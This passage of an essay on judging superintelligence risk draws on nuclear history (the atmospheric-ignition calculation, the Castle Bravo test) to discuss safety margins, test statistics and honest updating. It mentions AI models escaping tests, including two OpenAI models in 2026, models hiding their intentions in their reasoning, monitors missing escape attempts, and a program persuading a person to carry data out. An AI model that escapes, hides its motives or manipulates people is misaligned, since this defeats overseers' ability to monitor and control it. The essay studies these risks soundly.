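If the safety factor stays above 1, the reaction dies out. The physicists didn't know exactly how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed a rate much higher than they thought realistic. Even then, the safety factor never fell below about 1.6, and it got that low only at around 100 billion degrees, far hotter than any bomb they were considering could make the air. They also identified another way for the air to lose energy, which they had left out of the main calculation and which made ignition even harder.

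This method can work without a precedent because it relies on physical laws tested in other settings. It can also work when a value is unknown, as long as the conclusion holds even under a far too pessimistic assumption about that value. Still, the report recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

There is no comparable theory of AI. Researchers can't yet calculate a ratio that shows whether a system will stay under control, and they don't agree on what they would need to measure. Theory can set narrower limits. For example, a computer with no physical connection to a network can't send data over that network, however intelligent the program running on it is. But the program may persuade a person to carry the data out.

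### What Castle Bravo adds

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got about 15. Most of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-7, which they thought would contribute almost nothing. But fast neutrons inside the bomb split the lithium-7 and produced tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and the extra fusion made the explosion larger. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's 23 crew members died within months.

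Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers can roughly calculate a nuclear weapon's power before building it. That is usually true, but the Castle Bravo test was far more powerful than predicted, and its fallout harmed people. This strengthens their wider argument, because it shows that even experts in a mature science can miss something important, and engineers understand AI much less well than the bomb's designers understood physics.

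The test also shows what a safety factor can and can't do. Suppose the atmospheric calculation had underestimated the energy from fusion by the same factor of 2.5. The lowest safety factor would have been

1.6 ÷ 2.5 = 0.64,

which is below 1, so on paper the air could have burned at that temperature. In reality the atmosphere was much better protected than this suggests, since no bomb could reach the temperature and the assumed fusion rate was already too high. But 1.6 would not have been a comfortable margin by itself.

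A safety margin helps when people have measured a known process badly, but it may not help if they have left a process out, as the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb did. Engineers partly guard against this by testing at a smaller scale first, where a surprise does less damage. OpenAI did something similar when it put its largest training run on hold and used smaller ones to check its safeguards.

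### What tests on weaker systems can show

Tests on weaker AI systems can reveal failures that nobody predicted, but a clean record proves less than it seems to. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3 percent, since at that rate it would have a 5 percent chance of passing them all:

(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5 percent.

According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI used 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations. At a failure rate of 0.3 percent, about 30 of them would misbehave. If one failure could be catastrophic, 1,000 clean tests would be far too few. If the agents were copies with the same flaw, nearly all of them might misbehave in the same situation, so the average failure rate would be a poor guide.

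This calculation also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. Developers can partly check this by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in it.

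A safety margin for AI would mean stopping well short of the capability level at which tests suggest control might fail. If researchers found that their monitoring began to miss escape attempts at a certain level, they could refuse to train anything close to it until the monitoring improved. The size of the gap should depend on how much a new model can surprise its makers. They can estimate this by checking their predictions for earlier models against the results, though Castle Bravo is a reminder that the next surprise may be larger than any before it.

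### When "unprecedented" becomes an excuse

A fair objection to calling superintelligence unprecedented is that people can use the claim to dismiss any inconvenient evidence. Someone who expects disaster can dismiss evidence from well-behaved models on the grounds that a superintelligence will be different, and someone who expects no trouble can dismiss reactor accidents and arms races for the same reason.

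*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) explains why people who fear superintelligence find it hard to give the details skeptics reasonably ask for. If a human can fully describe a route to catastrophe, then finding that route doesn't require superhuman intelligence. A very convincing warning may also lead people to prevent the disaster, and many who can think of a workable route don't want to publish it. Nielsen contrasts this with the warning Szilard and Einstein sent to President Roosevelt, which named uranium and described a nuclear chain reaction.

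These are good reasons not to expect a complete story, but they aren't evidence that the danger is real, because they would also apply to fears about almost any powerful technology that doesn't exist yet. People who worry about superintelligence still need evidence, such as models escaping from tests or training that fails to produce the intended behavior.

Ignoring what is new about a technology can be just as misleading. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer of the Second World War, predicted "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well. But his experience was all with chemical explosives, and it misled him because nuclear fission works differently.

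One way to tell an honest appeal to novelty from an excuse is to ask what would change the person's mind. Suppose somebody puts the chance of catastrophe at 30 percent, and would raise it to 40 percent if a model escaped from testing in the next year. If they think such an escape is as likely as not, a year without one must lower their estimate to 20 percent, because today's estimate has to equal the average of the two:

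0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 20 = 30 percent.

The two changes needn't be the same size. If this person thought an escape had only a 10 percent chance, a quiet year would lower the estimate to just under 29 percent. So people can honestly treat an escape as alarming and a quiet year as only slightly reassuring, provided they thought beforehand that an escape was unlikely. But they can't treat both as signs of growing danger. Likewise, if people who expect superintelligence to be safe would count a year without escapes as reassuring, they have to become more worried when a model escapes, as two of OpenAI's did in 2026.
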